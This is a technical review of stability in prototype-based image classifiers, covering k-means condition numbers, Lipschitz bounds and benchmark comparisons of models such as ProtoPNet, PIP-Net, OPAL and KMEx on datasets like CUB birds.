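These theorems do not directly describe Lloyd's algorithm, which may not find the global optimum. In von Luxburg's terms, a new sample makes the cluster boundaries "jitter", while a new starting point can make the solution "jump" to a different local optimum. More data reduces jittering but does not necessarily prevent jumping. Von Luxburg suspects that jumping matters more, because two local optima usually differ more than two slightly shifted versions of the same optimum.

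The choice of k affects the stability of the actual k-means algorithm. von Luxburg describes a proof by Bubeck and colleagues for data from two well-separated bell curves on a line. With two clusters and a suitable start, k-means reliably places one centre near each peak. With three, it splits one curve in about half of the runs and the other curve in the rest. KMEx usually fits five prototypes per class whatever the data look like. If a bird species had only two distinct plumages, the extra three prototypes could fall in different places from run to run. Keeping the best of many restarts would help only if one arrangement had a clearly lower clustering error than the others.

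### When similar costs mean similar prototypes

The square becomes a near-tie if it is 1.01 wide and 1 high. One split now costs 1 and the other 1.02, so the best grouping is unique, but a small change in the data could reverse the order. Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, measure how exposed a data set is to this problem. For a reference grouping, let D be the largest distance from any point to its own centre and Δ the smallest distance between two centres. The margin γ is the gap left between the clusters if each one fills a ball of radius D. For k-means, the condition number is

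$$\kappa=\left(\frac{D}{\gamma}\right)^2,\qquad \gamma=\Delta-2D .$$

Li and Cao use it to bound p, the share of points that a solution puts in a different group from the reference. If the reference is the best grouping and the solution costs a fraction δ more, then, up to a constant factor,

$$p\ \lesssim\ \kappa\,\delta+\text{a term for how far the centres have moved}.$$

The bound requires a positive margin, and the centres must have moved by less than that margin.

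In the four-point example, D is 0.5 and the centres are 3 apart, so the margin is 2 and κ is about 0.06. A solution whose objective value is 2% above the best has a first term of about 0.001. In the near-square, the margin is only 0.01 and κ is 2,500, so the same 2% excess gives a first term of 50, which is useless because a share cannot exceed 1. For the exact square, the margin is zero and the bound does not apply.

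The 2006 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues applies only as samples grow without limit, and only to an algorithm that finds the optimum. Li and Cao's bound applies to a single finite data set and to any solution with a low enough cost, however it was found. If κ is small, two runs that both come close to the best cost must produce similar groupings, which is the best justification for keeping the lowest-cost result from many restarts. But a low κ does not ensure that any run gets that close, as the split with a cost of 9 shows.

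Prototype models may often fail the separation condition, because k-means divides the images of a single class, and photographs of one species may vary gradually, with no gap between groups. Small groups make the condition harder to meet. For two clusters, Li and Cao prove that k-means recovers the intended groups if their centres are more than 2 + 2/√c radii apart, where c is the share of points in the smaller group. The condition requires a distance of about 4.8 radii when the groups are equal, and about 11 radii when a rare plumage makes up 5% of the photographs. It is sufficient rather than necessary, but they show that it has the right order of magnitude.

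Points near the middle of a cluster have a larger margin than points at its edge, and Li and Cao show that the middle points can all be clustered correctly even when some edge points are not. This helps prototype explanations because the image shown to the user usually lies near the middle. But the centre can still move. Under an additional assumption about the shape of the objective, their bound on its movement is proportional to D√δ. A solution whose objective value is 1% worse than the best could therefore have a centre displaced by about a tenth of the cluster's radius, up to a constant factor, which is enough to change which photograph the user sees when two are nearly equidistant from the centre.

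Li and Cao also recommend treating disagreement between restarts as information. If the runs reach different objective values, the optimisation may be causing the disagreement, and more restarts can help. If the values are nearly equal but the groupings differ, several groupings fit the data about equally well. For instance, *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) found only moderate agreement between starts on random data without structure, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.33. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026), by contrast, 42 of 50 random starts on fixed features matched a reference result.

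They turn this into a practical check that estimates κ from the fitted clusters and δ from the best objective value among the restarts. But if every restart misses the optimum, the check underestimates δ and makes the result look more reliable than it is.

### Medoids, mixtures and matrix factorisation

k-medoids requires each prototype to be an actual data point, usually the one with the smallest total distance to the rest of its cluster. The user then sees the prototype itself and not a neighbour of an average. Li and Cao prove that the medoids match the reference exactly once the excess cost is smaller than the cheapest possible swap of one prototype for another. But if two photographs are almost equally central, that swap costs very little and the guarantee covers almost nothing. A medoid also cannot shift slightly, so if a new sample omits its photograph, another one has to replace it.

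A Gaussian mixture describes the density of the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread. Gautam and colleagues wanted their prototypes to lie at the peaks of such a density. They used k-means as an approximation because fitting a mixture to sparse data in many dimensions takes a lot of computation. Describing the full shape of one cloud in 512 dimensions takes 131,328 numbers, far more than 30 photographs can determine. The result of fitting a mixture also depends on the starting point, so it has no obvious stability advantage over k-means.

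Matrix factorisation has more direct evidence. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, extract part prototypes from an ordinary trained classifier. For each class, they stack the region embeddings of its training images into a matrix F and look for two matrices without negative entries that approximately reproduce it:

$$\min_{E,P\ \ge 0}\ \lVert F-EP\rVert^2 .$$

The k rows of P are the initial prototypes, and E records how strongly each one contributes to each region. A region can combine several prototypes, whereas k-means assigns it to a single cluster. Contributions cannot cancel each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts. With three prototypes per species, Tan and colleagues found that the prototypes corresponded to the head, belly and wing.

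These prototypes do not yet explain the classifier's score, which depends on one vector v per class in the final linear layer. Tan and colleagues therefore scale the prototypes to approximate v, then divide the remainder among them so that the sum is exact:

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\alpha_i p_i+r_i).$$

They choose each correction r so that its heat map resembles that of its prototype p. Unlike with KMEx, the original predictions stay exactly the same.

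Tan and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' consistency and stability scores to compare their own method with six jointly trained models, including ProtoPNet, on the CUB birds. For each encoder, the table gives the scores of Tan's method and the best score that any of the six models achieved, in percent.

| Encoder | Consistency, factorisation | Consistency, best jointly trained | Stability, factorisation | Stability, best jointly trained |
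|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 62.3 | 53.3 | 79.5 | 66.3 |
| ResNet152 | 60.0 | 50.7 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| VGG19 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 65.2 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 66.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 60.0 | 62.2 | 80.7 | 67.5 |

Factorisation had the highest stability score on four of the five encoders, by 10 to 17 percentage points, although its training included no stability constraint. On the fifth, VGG19, it scored below four of the six jointly trained models. These are good results for prototypes made after training, but they measure stability under image noise. They don't compare two factorisations of the same embeddings, so they don't show how stable the prototypes are when the factorisation is refitted.

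The comparison also changes several things at once. Tan and colleagues trained their encoders with a simpler procedure than the other models use, and they used three prototypes per species where ProtoPNet has ten. The smaller number does not seem to explain the advantage, since they report that more prototypes would increase it. How they divide the remainder matters more. On ResNet34, dividing it in proportion to the scaling factors gave much lower scores than dividing it to match the heat maps. With five or ten prototypes, matching the heat maps even improved on the initial scores.

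Much of the method's accuracy also comes from the corrections. On ImageNet, with a ResNet34 and three prototypes per class, the initial prototypes alone classified 16.4% of images correctly, and the corrections raised this to 75.1%. A heat map may therefore show a steady and recognisable part while the classifier relies largely on the correction added to the prototype. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method will struggle to find prototypes for an object's parts if the trained encoder does not extract distinct features for that object.

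## The case that stability has to be trained into the model

Tan and colleagues caution that their method depends on the features the encoder has already learned, and this caveat also applies to stability. *OPAL* extends it to every method that works on a frozen encoder, because such a method cannot change the embeddings it explains. If faint noise moves the embedding of a woodpecker image a long way, the nearest prototype can change, however well k-means has placed the centres.

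### How far noise can move an embedding

Let f be the encoder, x a photograph, and x′ a disturbed copy that differs from x by at most δ. Suppose that the encoder stretches differences around x by a factor of at most L. Then

$$\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\ \le\ L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert\ \le\ L\delta .$$

The smallest L that works is the encoder's Lipschitz constant around x. It measures how sensitive the embedding is to changes in the photograph.

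Now let d₁ be the distance from the embedding to the nearest prototype and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The embedding moves by at most Lδ, so no distance to a prototype can change by more than that. After the disturbance, the distance to the nearest prototype is at most d₁ + Lδ, and the distance to any other prototype is at least d₂ − Lδ. The nearest prototype therefore stays the same whenever

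$$d_1+L\delta<d_2-L\delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d_2-d_1>2L\delta .$$

Suppose the two distances are 3.0 and 3.8, and δ is 0.1. With L = 5, the embedding can move by up to 0.5. If it moves straight towards the second prototype and away from the first, the distances become 3.5 and 3.3, and the user sees a different prototype. The inequality does not rule this out, because 2Lδ is 1.0 and the gap is 0.8. With L = 3, the embedding can move by at most 0.3. Even in the worst case, the distances are 3.3 and 3.5, so the explanation cannot change.

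The same inequality shows when the box of a part prototype stays in place. Here, d₁ and d₂ are the distances from one prototype to the two closest regions of the photograph, and L limits how far each region's embedding can move. Neighbouring regions often have similar embeddings, which makes the gap between d₁ and d₂ small, but a jump to a neighbouring region moves the box only slightly.

Clustering can change the gap, because different centres lie at different distances from the photograph's embedding, but it can't change L, which depends only on the encoder. The k-means objective doesn't reward a large gap, because it includes only the distance from each embedding to its own centre. It can therefore leave a photograph about halfway between two centres, with a gap of almost zero. Training the encoder can reduce L and move embeddings away from the borders between prototypes.

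Training has to increase the ratio of the gap to L, because a smaller L doesn't help if the gap shrinks by the same factor. For example, dividing every embedding by ten divides both L and all the distances by ten, so the explanations are exactly as stable as before. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out this trade-off in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*.

### Guarantees for nearest-prototype classifiers

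Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove a guarantee of this kind for the predicted class. They study models that, like KMEx, give an input the class of its nearest prototype. For a correctly classified input z with class y, the smallest change that can alter the prediction has a size of at least

$$\frac12\Big(\min_{\text{other classes}}\lVert z-p\rVert-\min_{\text{class }y}\lVert z-p\rVert\Big).$$

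Saralajew and colleagues proved a similar bound in 2020 for a narrower set of distance measures. Voráček and Hein later showed that the triangle inequality alone is enough. Khan and colleagues account for an encoder with Lipschitz constant L by converting a guaranteed radius of ε in the embedding space to a radius of ε/L in the input space. When the model compares pixels directly, there is no encoder, and L is 1.

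Half the gap is a cautious estimate. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the border between two prototypes is a flat surface, and the embedding's exact distance from it is

$$\frac{d_2^2-d_1^2}{2\,\lVert p_1-p_2\rVert}.$$

In the example with distances 3.0 and 3.8, the numerator is 5.44. If the embedding lies on the line between the two prototypes, they are 6.8 apart and the border is 0.4 away, which is half the gap. If the prototypes are only 2 apart, the border is 1.36 away, and even L = 5 cannot cause a switch. Voráček and Hein found a large difference in practice too. For a model with 4,000 prototypes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the half-gap rule guaranteed an average radius of 0.39, while the exact radius averaged 1.99. An explanation can therefore be much more stable than the 2Lδ condition guarantees.

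When a class has several prototypes, a guarantee that the predicted class will stay the same does not cover the explanation. Suppose a woodpecker's embedding lies at distances 3.0 and 3.1 from two woodpecker prototypes and 3.8 from the nearest sparrow prototype. With L = 3 and δ = 0.1, the prediction is safe because the gap between the classes, 0.8, is larger than 2Lδ, which is 0.6. But the distances to the two woodpecker prototypes differ by only 0.1, so noise may change which woodpecker the user sees. KMEx fits five prototypes to the images of each class, so such small gaps could be common.

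Gradient descent can enlarge the gaps even without an encoder. Voráček and Hein trained their digit prototypes to maximise a version of the guaranteed radius. The model classified 73.0% of test digits correctly under every change of length 1.58, compared with 47.3% for a classifier that used all the training images as prototypes.

Their experiment with an encoder shows that a wide gap can give little protection when L is not controlled. They trained prototypes on embeddings from AlexNet, an older convolutional network whose weights they kept fixed. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The model classified 80.3% of the photographs correctly. For 40.5%, they could guarantee the correct answer under any change up to a set distance in the embedding space. They then attacked the pixels directly. Accuracy fell to 49% when each pixel value could change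 by 1/255 of its range, to 2% at 4/255, and to zero at 8/255. The prototypes were well placed for the embeddings, but the encoder turned tiny changes in the pixels into large changes in the embeddings.

### Joint training without a stability constraint

ProtoPNet can adjust its encoder, but none of its three losses compares a photograph with a disturbed copy. The cross-entropy and separation losses reward the encoder for pushing different classes apart, which it can do by enlarging small differences between images. Khan and colleagues describe this effect on MNIST, even in networks trained with an extra loss that penalises sensitivity. As the classification loss fell, the network first spread out its embeddings to separate the classes and became more sensitive to its input. The extra loss began to dominate only after that.

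According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that ProtoPNet struggles with compression artefacts and with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead a network. Huang and colleagues cite the same work as observing that a slight disturbance can easily move a prototype's match to a very different part of the object. The compression problem is more worrying for everyday use because it requires no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues meant their work as a warning and did not reject prototype models altogether.

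Huang and colleagues then measured how common the problem is by applying their consistency and stability scores to five jointly trained models on the CUB bird dataset and to three versions of their own model. The results below are percentages for a ResNet34 encoder.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
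| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 52.9 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| Revised ProtoPNet with score aggregation | 67.5 | 69.9 | 83.6 |
| The same with shallow-deep alignment | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

Every model in the table learned its prototypes by gradient descent, yet the stability scores range from 21.6% to 72.1%. In ProtoPNet, noise changed the annotated parts inside the box in nearly half of cases, and only about one prototype in seven matched the same part across birds. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift with the bird's pose. TesNet, which has the highest scores of the five earlier models, gives each species its own set of directions in the embedding space and adds several losses that constrain them.

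More accurate models generally had higher stability scores in this benchmark, so stability did not require giving up accuracy. But high accuracy did not guarantee stability. With a ResNet50 encoder pretrained on a large collection of nature photographs, ProtoTree classified 82.2% of the birds correctly but had a stability score of only 18.4%.

### What the individual constraints change

Huang and colleagues started their own model from a revised ProtoPNet with an orthogonality loss, which they took from Deformable ProtoPNet. If the rows of the matrix Pₖ are the prototypes of class k, the loss is

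$$\sum_{k}\lVert P_kP_k^{\top}-I\rVert^2 .$$

The product contains the dot product of every pair of prototypes in the class, and I is the identity matrix. The loss is zero when all the prototypes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are. For the prototypes (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the dot product is 0.8 and the loss is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28.

Orthogonality can help by allowing a larger gap between an embedding's distances to two prototypes. By the triangle inequality, this gap is never larger than the distance between the prototypes. The first pair in the example is about 0.63 apart and the second about 1.41, so the largest possible gap is more than twice as large for the second pair. Orthogonality also discourages a class from having several near-copies of the same prototype.

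The revised model scored 52.9% for consistency and 66.3% for stability, far above the original ProtoPNet. This improvement can't be credited to orthogonality alone, because the revision also replaced the similarity function and changed other training settings. The revision also did not always improve stability under noise. On the VGG19 encoder, the stability score fell from 60.4% to 56.9%, and on DenseNet121 the two models' scores were almost equal.

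Score aggregation changes how prototypes affect the prediction. In ProtoPNet's final layer, the prototypes of one species can influence the scores of all the others. Huang and colleagues give the example of the chipping sparrow and the field sparrow, whose wings are almost the same. A prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing should match that wing wherever it appears, but training also pushes it not to match the field sparrow's wing. They also found that the last stage of ProtoPNet's training can give a prototype a negative weight for its own species, so that a good match lowers that species' score.

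Their replacement computes the score of class k from its own prototypes only:

$$\mathrm{score}_k(x)=\sum_{j\in\text{class }k}\tilde w_j\,g_j(x),\qquad \tilde w_j=\frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_{i\in\text{class }k}e^{w_i}} .$$

Here gⱼ is the similarity score of prototype j, and the weights w are learned. The adjusted weights are positive and add up to 1 within a class. Two prototypes with scores of 6 and 4 and equal weights give the class a score of 5, regardless of the scores of other species' prototypes. Both sparrows can now have a wing prototype. On ResNet34, the average number of similar prototypes in other classes rose from 3.9 to 8.5 per prototype.

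Aggregation raised the consistency score from 52.9% to 67.5% and the stability score from 66.3% to 69.9%. Both scores rose on all five encoders, consistency by 6 to 15 percentage points and stability by 2 to 5. The smaller gain in stability makes sense, because aggregation mainly removes a conflict over what a prototype should match and does not directly limit how far noise can move an embedding.

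The next addition, shallow-deep alignment, applies to the encoder. A part prototype is useful only if the embedding at each position describes what the photograph shows there. In the deep layers of a network, each position also receives information from far away, so the embedding at the wing's position may partly describe the head. Positions in the shallow layers draw on a smaller area and preserve location better.

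For each photograph, Huang and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between every pair of regions in a shallow layer, and do the same in the deep layer that the prototypes use. With N regions, and t for these similarities, the alignment loss is

$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\max\big(|t^{\mathrm{deep}}_{ij}-t^{\mathrm{shallow}}_{ij}|-0.1,\ 0\big).$$

Suppose a wing region and a patch of sky have a similarity of 0.2 in the shallow layer and 0.7 in the deep layer. The difference is 0.5, so this pair contributes 0.4 to the sum. If the deep similarity were 0.25, the pair would contribute nothing. The shallow similarities are a fixed target, so training has to adjust the deep layer to fit them.

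Alignment raised the ResNet34 scores to 70.6% for consistency and 72.1% for stability. Across the encoders, it added 2 to 6 points to each score, and the gain in stability was largest on the two DenseNets. Huang and colleagues added alignment after aggregation, so these figures measure what it contributes to a model that already has the other changes, not how well it would work alone.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* describes PIP-Net, a model trained directly to find the same prototypes in two altered versions of each photograph. Each channel of the encoder's output acts as a prototype, so the model has no separate prototype vectors. A softmax at every position makes the channel values positive with a sum of 1, which encourages each patch to belong to a single prototype. An alignment loss penalises the model when the same patch belongs to different prototypes in the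 two versions, for example when a patch of wing has the values 0.9 and 0.1 in one version and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other.

An encoder could minimize this loss by assigning every patch of every photograph to the same prototype. Its L would be zero, but so would every gap, and the explanations would be useless. PIP-Net therefore adds a loss that requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of training images. It trains the encoder with these two losses first and adds the classification loss later. The agreement between versions comes closest of the four constraints to the 2Lδ argument, because it limits how much the output changes when the input does, though only for the kinds of alteration used in training.

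### How the constrained models compare

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compared PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on four data sets: birds, cars and two collections of animal photographs. All three models used a ResNet50 encoder and the same 7 × 7 grid of regions. The test made small, simultaneous changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, along with small amounts of noise, blur and JPEG compression. It then measured how the locations and scores of the five most active prototypes changed.

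PIP-Net's prototypes were the most robust in both location and score. All the models had trained on images with altered colours and shapes, so training on such images does not seem to have the same effect as requiring the same prototypes for two versions of one image, as PIP-Net does. However, the models also differ in other ways, such as the softmax.

PIP-Net did less well when the test ranked the prototypes by score. The softmax keeps all scores between 0 and 1, so the top prototypes often have nearly equal scores, and a tiny change can reverse their order. This matters if the user sees only the top few, because a different prototype can appear first even when every match stays in the same place.

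*OPAL* provides a more recent comparison on the CUB birds, using Huang and colleagues' scores with Gaussian noise. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |

PIP-Net has by far the highest stability score, although only half of its prototypes match the same part across different birds. LucidPPN, which learns colour and shape separately and gets its initial parts from another network, has the highest consistency score but a much lower stability score. ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet, has a moderate stability score and a very low consistency score. Training a model to withstand noise is evidently different from training it to give each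 prototype a fixed meaning.

Part of the difference between the old and new models may come from their encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints. The rows for ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool repeat results that Huang and colleagues obtained with a ResNet152, while OPAL's main experiments use ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network.

Unusually, OPAL fixes its prototypes before training instead of learning them. Each of the 200 species gets five coordinate axes of the embedding space as its prototypes, for a total of 1,000 orthogonal axes. Gradient descent then trains the encoder to bring the images of each species close to that species' axes. As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the prototypes compete for each region. For each prototype, the model then uses only the region with the strongest response.

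In an ablation, adding these last two steps raised the model's consistency from 40.3% to 50.5% and its stability from 65.1% to 75.9%, while accuracy barely changed, from 85.0% to 85.6%. Both versions used the same fixed axes as prototypes, so the improvement must have come from the way the model produces and combines its features.

Because the axes are fixed, the matching distance between two training runs of OPAL is always zero, even if the third woodpecker axis responds to the head in one run and to the tail in the other.

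### Constraining the encoder and clustering afterwards

Most of these constraints act on the encoder, which suggests an objection to the case for joint training. One could train the encoder with a stability constraint, freeze it, and then compute the prototypes with k-means. The clustered prototypes would benefit from the smaller L, since L does not depend on how the prototypes are found. They would also keep the advantages of a frozen encoder when the prototype step is repeated.

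Khan and colleagues tested something close to this, although they fitted the prototypes by gradient descent. They first trained small convolutional networks as ordinary classifiers with an extra loss,

$$\sum_i\max\big(\lVert f(x_i)-f(y_i)\rVert^2-L^2\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2,\ 0\big),$$

where yᵢ is a copy of the training image xᵢ with random noise. The loss penalises the encoder whenever it stretches the difference between the two images by more than the chosen L. They then froze the encoder and fitted one prototype per class. With a single prototype per class, the predicted class changes exactly when the nearest prototype does, so an attack on the prediction is also an attack on the explanation.

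The table compares prototypes on ordinary and constrained encoders. The last two columns give the average size of the change that a strong attack needed to alter the prediction. Imagenette is a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
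| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On the handwritten digits, the constraint nearly doubled the change that the attack needed, and the benefit clearly remained after the separate prototype step. Under another attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.2 of its range, the constrained model classified about 53% of the digits correctly, while every unconstrained model was close to zero. The results for colour photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the constrained model did best under two other attacks but gained nothing under this one. On Imagenette, the small gain was within the variation between runs, and accuracy fell by 9 percentage points.

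One reason is that the loss discourages a large L without ruling it out. At the end of training, the encoder exceeded the limit for 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. A heavier penalty enforces the limit more strictly but can make the classifier much less accurate. On Imagenette, increasing the weight of the loss from 1 to 100 reduced violations from 98% to 13% of pairs, but accuracy fell from 76% to 31%.

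The prototype step still made a difference. Khan and colleagues found that the prototype classifier withstood attacks better than two linear classifiers on the same ordinary encoders. They attribute this to prototype training widening the margin between classes. k-means does not optimise for that margin, so replacing their prototypes with cluster centres would keep L but might reduce the gap.

Clustering would probably preserve some constraints better than others. PIP-Net's softmax encourages each region's embedding to lie near one of the coordinate axes, so k-means might find centres close to the prototypes the model already has. Orthogonality is more likely to be lost, because it is a condition on the prototypes themselves and k-means does not enforce it. Clustering during training would let the encoder adapt to the centres, whereas a frozen encoder cannot.

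If stability requires training a special encoder first, KMEx also loses part of its appeal, which is that it can convert existing classifiers with little extra work.

However, training for stability may not always be necessary. Tan and colleagues' factorised prototypes, which had no stability constraint, scored higher for stability than Huang and colleagues' complete model on four of the five encoders. On ResNet34, for example, they scored 79.5% against 72.1%. The complete model scored higher for consistency on all five. The two methods trained their encoders differently, so the difference in stability under noise could come from the prototype step or the encoder.

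## A direct comparison of k-means prototypes with three trained models

Gautam and colleagues compared KMEx with three jointly trained models on the same seven image datasets, mostly using the same type of encoder. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST small pictures of clothes, and SVHN photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain photographs in ten classes, and the version of QuickDraw they used contains sketches of ten kinds of animal or food. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, which the models had to classify as male or female.

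The three trained models were ProtoPNet, FLINT and *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022). ProtoVAE's encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread, and the model draws a random embedding from that distribution. The model compares this embedding with the prototypes, and a decoder network is trained to reconstruct the image from the same embedding. The decoder can also turn a prototype into a picture, so the user doesn't have to rely on the nearest training image.

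Every model had five prototypes per class, or 20 on CelebA. Each prototype represented a whole image, including ProtoPNet's, because Gautam and colleagues averaged its region embeddings. The encoder was a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet, except for ProtoVAE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Gautam and colleagues report in their appendix that ProtoVAE failed to converge on some data sets with an encoder of that size, so on these four it used the small networks from the 2022 study, which have four convolutional layers, or eight for SVHN.

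Converting the ordinary ResNet34 with KMEx changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on any data set. The trained models were sometimes more accurate than KMEx and sometimes less. ProtoPNet, for example, scored 94.4% against KMEx's 92.4% on SVHN, but 88.1% against 91.9% on STL-10.

### Robustness on the seven data sets

Gautam and colleagues call explanations robust if similar images yield similar explanations, which is perturbation stability. However, they measured robustness by the area under the relevance-ordering curve, which doesn't involve comparing two explanations. Larger areas are better, and the maximum is 1. They made the heat maps by tracing a prototype's similarity score back through the encoder to the pixels, a technique from *This looks more like that* (2021). For the original ResNet34, which has no prototypes, they traced the class probability instead.

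| Data | Original ResNet34 | KMEx | ProtoPNet | FLINT | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.397 | 0.401 | 0.572 | 0.116 | 0.200 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.360 | 0.379 | 0.339 | 0.142 | 0.291 |
| SVHN | 0.318 | 0.317 | 0.388 | 0.098 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.354 | 0.347 | 0.313 | 0.133 | 0.332 |
| STL-10 | 0.466 | 0.454 | 0.445 | 0.090 | 0.113 |
| QuickDraw | 0.688 | 0.686 | 0.667 | 0.108 | 0.129 |
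| CelebA | 0.671 | 0.616 | 0.698 | 0.484 | 0.832 |

KMEx scores within 0.02 of the original network on six data sets and 0.055 below it on CelebA. By this measure, the conversion changes robustness little, as expected, because the two models share an encoder and the heat map depends on every layer of it.

KMEx is not consistently worse than the trained models. Its area is larger than FLINT's on all seven data sets, ProtoVAE's on five and ProtoPNet's on four, although its lead over ProtoPNet on STL-10 is tiny. The trained models' areas also vary widely. On SVHN they range from 0.098 to 0.680, with KMEx in between.

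Some of the low values probably have little to do with the heat maps. A model that always divides its probability evenly among ten classes has an area of 0.1, whatever order the pixels are removed in. With two classes, the area is 0.5. FLINT's areas are between 0.09 and 0.15 on the ten-class data and 0.484 on CelebA, and Gautam and colleagues describe its curves as relatively flat. ProtoVAE's areas on STL-10 and QuickDraw are in the same range as FLINT's ten-class areas. Both models classify those images well, but accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so an accurate model can still have nearly even probabilities. The high values on CelebA are also less impressive, because a two-class model with even probabilities would already have an area of 0.5.

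ProtoVAE's result on MNIST does suggest that its heat maps are poor. Its curve stayed below the one for pixels replaced in random order, so replacing the pixels ranked least relevant did more damage than replacing random ones.

### Whether training for stability explains the results

Gautam and colleagues expected KMEx not to improve robustness because, unlike the other models, it does not enforce robust or stable prototypes during training. The table fits their explanation for KMEx, which inherits its encoder from the original network and scores almost the same, but their contrast with the other models is harder to support.

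None of ProtoPNet's losses compares an image with a disturbed copy. Nor do any of the six losses that Gautam and colleagues list for FLINT, which cover classification, fidelity to the input and to the original predictions, conciseness, entropy and diversity. Yet ProtoPNet has the largest area of any model on MNIST.

Only ProtoVAE has something like a stability constraint. It draws its embedding at random, so training exposes its classifier to small shifts in the embedding. Gautam and colleagues (2022) credit this design with making the embedding robust. However, the shifts occur after the encoder has processed the image. In terms of the 2Lδ condition, they can encourage wider gaps between prototypes, but they do not directly limit L, the encoder's sensitivity to changes in the pixels. ProtoVAE fell below KMEx on five of seven data sets, which suggests that the design is not enough to produce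 robust explanations.

Differences between encoders do not explain why ProtoVAE's area varies so much across datasets. Its two smallest areas and its largest were on STL-10, QuickDraw and CelebA, and it used a ResNet34 for all three.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the prototypes, because the encoders are also trained differently, though both are ResNet34s. ProtoPNet beats KMEx on MNIST by 0.572 to 0.401, but the difference could come from the prototypes, the encoder that ProtoPNet trained with them, the similarity function or the final layer.

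In the same study, Gautam and colleagues replaced KMEx's similarity function with several alternatives, including ProtoPNet's. KMEx was most robust with functions that keep changing as the distance grows, and less robust with functions that level off towards zero, as ProtoPNet's does.

This can happen without any change in the explanation. Suppose an image lies at distance 10 from a woodpecker prototype and 20 from a sparrow prototype. If the similarity is minus the distance, the scores are −10 and −20, and a softmax gives the woodpecker a probability of 99.995%. With ProtoPNet's similarity function, the scores are about 0.010 and 0.002, and the probability drops to 50.2%. The woodpecker prototype is nearest in both cases, so the user sees the same picture. But the relevance-ordering curve, which tracks the probability, starts at almost 1 with minus the distance and at about 0.5 with ProtoPNet's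 function.

### Standard deviations of 0.000

In the robustness table, Gautam and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.000 for KMEx and the original ResNet34 on every data set. ProtoPNet's deviations range from 0.005 to 0.107. These figures may not be enough to show that clustering produces the same explanations in every run while joint training does not.

The paper describes the figures as averages over 100 test images but does not specify what the deviations were calculated across. They are very unlikely to be across images, because every image would then need almost the same area. They are also unlikely to be across separately trained networks. The ResNet34's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 points over five runs on most of the data sets, so its areas would hardly agree to three decimals on all seven. More plausibly, both rows come from one trained network, perhaps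 evaluated repeatedly. The example command in Gautam's *KMEx*, the study's code repository, loads a single named run, and the repository gives no instructions for combining several.

This also affects the significance tests. Gautam and colleagues call the differences between KMEx and the original network significant because the deviations are so small. On SVHN the difference is 0.001, which could easily disappear or change sign with another seed if the deviations leave out the variation from retraining.

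Models with different prototypes can have the same area, so even a deviation of zero across real training runs would not show that their explanations agree. Checking agreement requires comparing the prototypes themselves across runs, and those runs take little time with KMEx. On MNIST, Gautam and colleagues report a full training time of 346 seconds for KMEx, compared with 3,597 for ProtoPNet and 5,030 for ProtoVAE.

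### Unused prototypes and faithful heat maps

Clustering did improve two other properties. The first is how many prototypes are "ghosted", which is Gautam and colleagues' term for prototypes that are never the most similar one for any training image. On MNIST, about 30 of ProtoPNet's 50 prototypes were ghosted on average. The second is how closely a model's heat maps match those of the original ResNet34. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the seven data sets.

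| Model | Ghosted prototypes | Divergence from the original heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| KMEx | 0% | 0.09–0.72 |
| ProtoPNet | 16–70% | 0.75–4.79 |
| FLINT | 6–25% | 0.70–4.41 |
| ProtoVAE | 0–64% | 0.43–4.27 |

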